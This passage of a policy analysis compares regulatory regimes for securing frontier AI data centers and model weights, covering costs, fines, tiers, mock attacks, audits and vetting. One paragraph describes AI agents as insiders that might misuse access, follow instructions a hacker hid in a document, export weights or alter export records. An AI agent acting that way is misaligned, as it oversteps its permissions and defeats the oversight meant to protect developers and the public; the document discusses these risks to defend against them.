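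Neither document is ready to become a regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation studied only training sites with a single owner and user. Guo and Tomlinson left out buildings, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff, which a related project will cover. As a shortcut, the foundation suggests starting with NIST's existing controls for high-impact federal systems and documenting what has to change for AI clusters. This is sensible because auditors already know those controls.

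The NIST draft is voluntary, and its comment period closed on September 25. The law firm Wiley Rein expects that the final version may become binding through federal contracts, as earlier NIST documents did (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). A developer could still avoid the requirements by turning down the contracts.

### One campus and ten other sites

Suppose a company owns a campus with 1 gigawatt of servers, where it trains its best model. It also keeps copies of the finished weights at ten smaller sites that serve customers. Each regime would reduce different harms:

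| Regime | Theft of weights | Sabotage of a training run | Loss of the campus | Grid disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A little, at the campus | Some | Yes, from cyberattacks | Yes, with NERC's data center standards and a ride-through rule |
| Nuclear | A little, at the campus | Some, by people on site | Yes, from attacks on the ground | No |
| Chemical | Yes, at all 11 sites | Some | Some | No |
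| Defense, if Congress extended it to commercial weights | Yes, at all 11 sites | Some | A little | No |

Under grid-style rules, the campus would probably count as high impact because of its size, while the ten smaller sites would have lighter duties or none, so a thief would target one of the smaller sites. The nuclear regime has a similar gap, since a regulator probably wouldn't require a large guard force at a rented hall near a city.

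The chemical program's approach is better against theft because it would cover every site that held the weights. The company would have to report each copy and get a security plan approved for each site, which would give it a reason to use fewer sites. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of a theft every year, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 10.5 percent with 11 sites and 4.9 percent with five. Real risks aren't independent, since one stolen administrator login might open all 11 sites, but fewer copies still give a thief fewer opportunities.

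The defense rules would help most against disloyal employees, through vetting and limits on who can see what. They would not address campuses dropping off the grid during a voltage dip.

The company could perhaps protect some of its serving sites much better. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators can already use proven technology to build highly secure sites for running models. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a chatbot with millions of users and frequent updates. A developer could reserve them for a model too dangerous to serve any other way.

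### Guards, slower computers and fines

Nuclear plants have roughly 140 guards each, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Its wage figures are about a decade old and leave out benefits, so $100,000 a year per guard is a reasonable estimate today. A guard force that size would cost the campus $14 million a year (140 × $100,000).

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of building a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A year of guards would cost $14 million, or about 0.03 percent of that. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported other estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Even at the lowest estimate, a year of guards would cost only about 0.04 percent as much as construction.

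Barriers and alarms would cost extra. The NRC estimated that one revision of its reactor security rules would cost the industry $115.71 million up front and $38.65 million a year, on top of the cost of its earlier orders. Across about 65 sites, that averages about $1.8 million up front and $600,000 a year per site, which the campus could also easily afford.

Guarding all 11 sites this heavily would take 1,540 guards and cost $154 million a year, but it would not stop a hacker from getting in remotely with a stolen login.

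If encryption and extra security checks slowed the computers enough to reduce the campus's useful output by 1 percent, the company would lose about $85 million worth of computing a year, six times the cost of the campus's guards. An AI developer has no ratepayers to cover that loss, so it would probably resist a rule requiring these measures much more than one requiring fences.

The grid's maximum fine would be too small to change OpenAI's decisions. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported figures that OpenAI had given investors. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is about $109 million a day. A violation lasting one day could cost a grid company up to $1,584,648, or about 21 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The average violation in Duke's settlement cost about $79,000, or about one minute of that revenue.

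The limit applies to each violation every day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost $578 million. That is 1.2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). But a limit in dollars doesn't rise as fast as the revenue of a fast-growing company. FERC raised the limit by 2.6 percent in January 2025 to account for inflation, while OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

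Mitch and colleagues describe a possible AI regime in which fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. They suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the cap would be $1 billion, which the fines would reach after 198 days. Their regulator could also halt training or deployment until the company fixed a serious problem. An idle campus would cost the company $23 million a day, so a halt would put pressure on it much sooner than the fines would.

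### Deciding which models to cover

An AI regulator would need different tiers for different harms. Tiers based on megawatts would work for grid disturbances but not for theft, since the ten small sites hold the same model weights as the campus.

Mitch and colleagues' illustrative regime would sort developers into tiers by how much computing they use to train a model. Above 10^26 operations, a developer would need regular audits, government penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in, and a plan for resisting state hackers. Between 10^23 and 10^26, it would need basic measures and a yearly audit. Below 10^23, it would register its models, adopt the basic measures and certify its own compliance.

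Fixed thresholds don't work well when models improve quickly. A two-year-old model may still be in the top tier after freely downloadable models have overtaken it, while a newer, more efficient model may be more capable but fall below the threshold. The regulator could use computing power to decide who must register, then test what each model can do and compare it with models anyone can download. It would have to move models down tiers as well as up, or developers would keep paying to guard models that were no longer worth stealing.

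The regulator should be able to change these thresholds without waiting for Congress. The nuclear industry changes more slowly than AI, yet the NRC acknowledged in its *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) that its existing physical security rules might not suit small and advanced reactors.

### Describing the attacker

A written threat description would suit AI better than most of the other features. It doesn't depend on how a model works, so a new model wouldn't make it obsolete. It would also prevent a developer from choosing a weak attacker to defend against, which the EU's code may allow. The regulator would have to review it at least every year, because AI is making attackers more capable.

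It is hard to decide how much of a foreign state's power a security standard should require companies to defend against. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a standard that requires developers to prevent sophisticated state hackers from reaching, copying or altering model weights. They would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4 on RAND's security scale, not SL5. This is wise, since RAND didn't think SL5 was possible in 2024, and a company that can't meet a standard can only ask for an exemption or pretend to comply.

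Congress could require the top tier to resist routine hacking by states by a set date. The government would be responsible for defending against missiles and would help defend against the most expensive spying operations. Unlike the nuclear rules, the requirement shouldn't excuse a company from stopping an ordinary intrusion just because the hacker works for a government.

### Mock attacks

Mock attacks would be practical because there are few companies to test. Mitch and colleagues suggest using hackers from the NSA or CISA, who already offer free services to defense contractors. A team could test each leading developer every year, compared with every three years at a nuclear plant, and again whenever a developer rebuilt the systems that store its weights. A new model wouldn't require another test if those systems stayed the same.

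Testers could try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights. If several terabytes left the network and nobody noticed, the developer would have a clear problem to fix.

No test team can match the budget of a top intelligence agency, but the developer could give the team a head start, such as an employee's login or control of one server, and see how much farther it gets. This would test the inner defenses without the months of work a spy might need to get inside.

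Developers would reasonably worry that testers might crash a training run. Testers could use a smaller copy of the cluster or work between runs, but either would make the exercise less realistic. It is also doubtful that CISA has enough skilled testers after losing about a third of its workforce.

### Outside audits

Self-assessment has failed in health care as well as in defense. In the early years of the federal health privacy rules, officials mostly relied on health companies to assess their own security. When officials began auditing a sample of companies, they found widespread violations, and many companies lacked basic protections for patients' records, according to Mitch and colleagues.

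An audit's reliability depends on the auditor and the tools. Researchers tested the scanners that payment card companies use for certification and found that some missed known flaws. Businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

There are also so few frontier developers that an auditor might have only five possible clients, and may hesitate to fail any of them for fear of losing one. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors and charging developers for the work, which would cost little compared with running a campus.

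A yearly visit would also miss a lot, because developers constantly change their models and software. Guo and Tomlinson say audits that capture a single moment don't suit AI data centers, and they call for automatic records of who uses the data and how. An auditor could check a sample of these records every month. The records should stay at the company rather than go to the government, because a hacker got into CISA's chemical security system.

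### Who writes the standards

Letting the industry write its own standards would work less well for AI than for the grid. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 GAO finding that NERC's cybersecurity standards didn't fully address the practices in a leading federal framework. The few frontier developers could also block a strict rule more easily than the grid's many companies can.

But government drafting can be slow. A 2020 GAO review found that DHS hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. A 1-gigawatt data center takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach full power, according to Epoch AI. A company could finish several campuses before a new standard applied to them.

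NIST could write the technical standard with the developers' help, and the regulator could then make it binding without an industry vote. Developers would still strongly influence the standard, because few outsiders know how their clusters work. The regulator should start with requirements for buildings and hardware, which are the hardest to change later, and update the software requirements more often.

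### Vetting people and software

Vetting employees remains useful when technology changes quickly, because people usually stay at a company longer than a model stays in use. It is also one of the few defenses against a spy who gets a job there. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers access to government vetting programs, since a private company can't search intelligence files. Only a few hundred people might need the deepest checks, so the government could cover much of the cost at little expense.

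Vetting wouldn't cover AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count as a new kind of insider. A background check can't show whether an agent will misuse its access or follow instructions a hacker has hidden in a document. Developers can limit what an agent may do and require a person to approve critical actions. An agent that helps write training software, for example, shouldn't be able to export weights or change the system that records exports.

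Contractors are also easy to overlook. A contract technician who updates the management controllers could do more damage than most researchers, so the rules should depend on what a person can access, not on job title or employer.

### Moving abroad

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers and help competitors in countries such as China, which may not have similar rules. This concern is serious if the rules delay new models by months, but much weaker for measures like guards and audits, which would cost far less than 1 percent of what a campus costs to run. Stolen weights would also help those competitors, probably more than a small delay would.

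A company can build its next campus in another country, though it can't move a finished one. It would mostly compare electricity, construction time, taxes and access to chips. Security rules could decide the choice when countries are otherwise close, especially if the rules delayed a building permit.

Congress could remove most of the incentive to move abroad by applying the rules to American developers wherever they keep their weights, much as the EU's AI Act applies regardless of where a company trained its model. Inspections abroad would require the host country's cooperation, which the developer could make a condition of building there. Congress still couldn't regulate a foreign developer with no American business.

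### The advantage to large companies

Security rules can protect big companies from smaller competitors because many of the costs are fixed. The Defense Department estimates that its strictest cybersecurity measures cost $21.1 million, which is about 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 42 percent for a startup with $50 million.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes a similar warning from ACT, a trade group for app developers. In comments on guidance for AI agents, ACT argued that rules written as if every company had the resources of a cloud giant would shut out small developers.

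Tiers based on a model's capabilities would exempt most startups. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to protect it, and its weights, if stolen, would be as dangerous as a larger company's. The rules would be hardest on small companies that want to run a frontier model on their own servers. They could use the developer's servers instead, but this would send more business to the largest companies and give them access to their customers' data. The government could pay for secure data centers that several small companies share.
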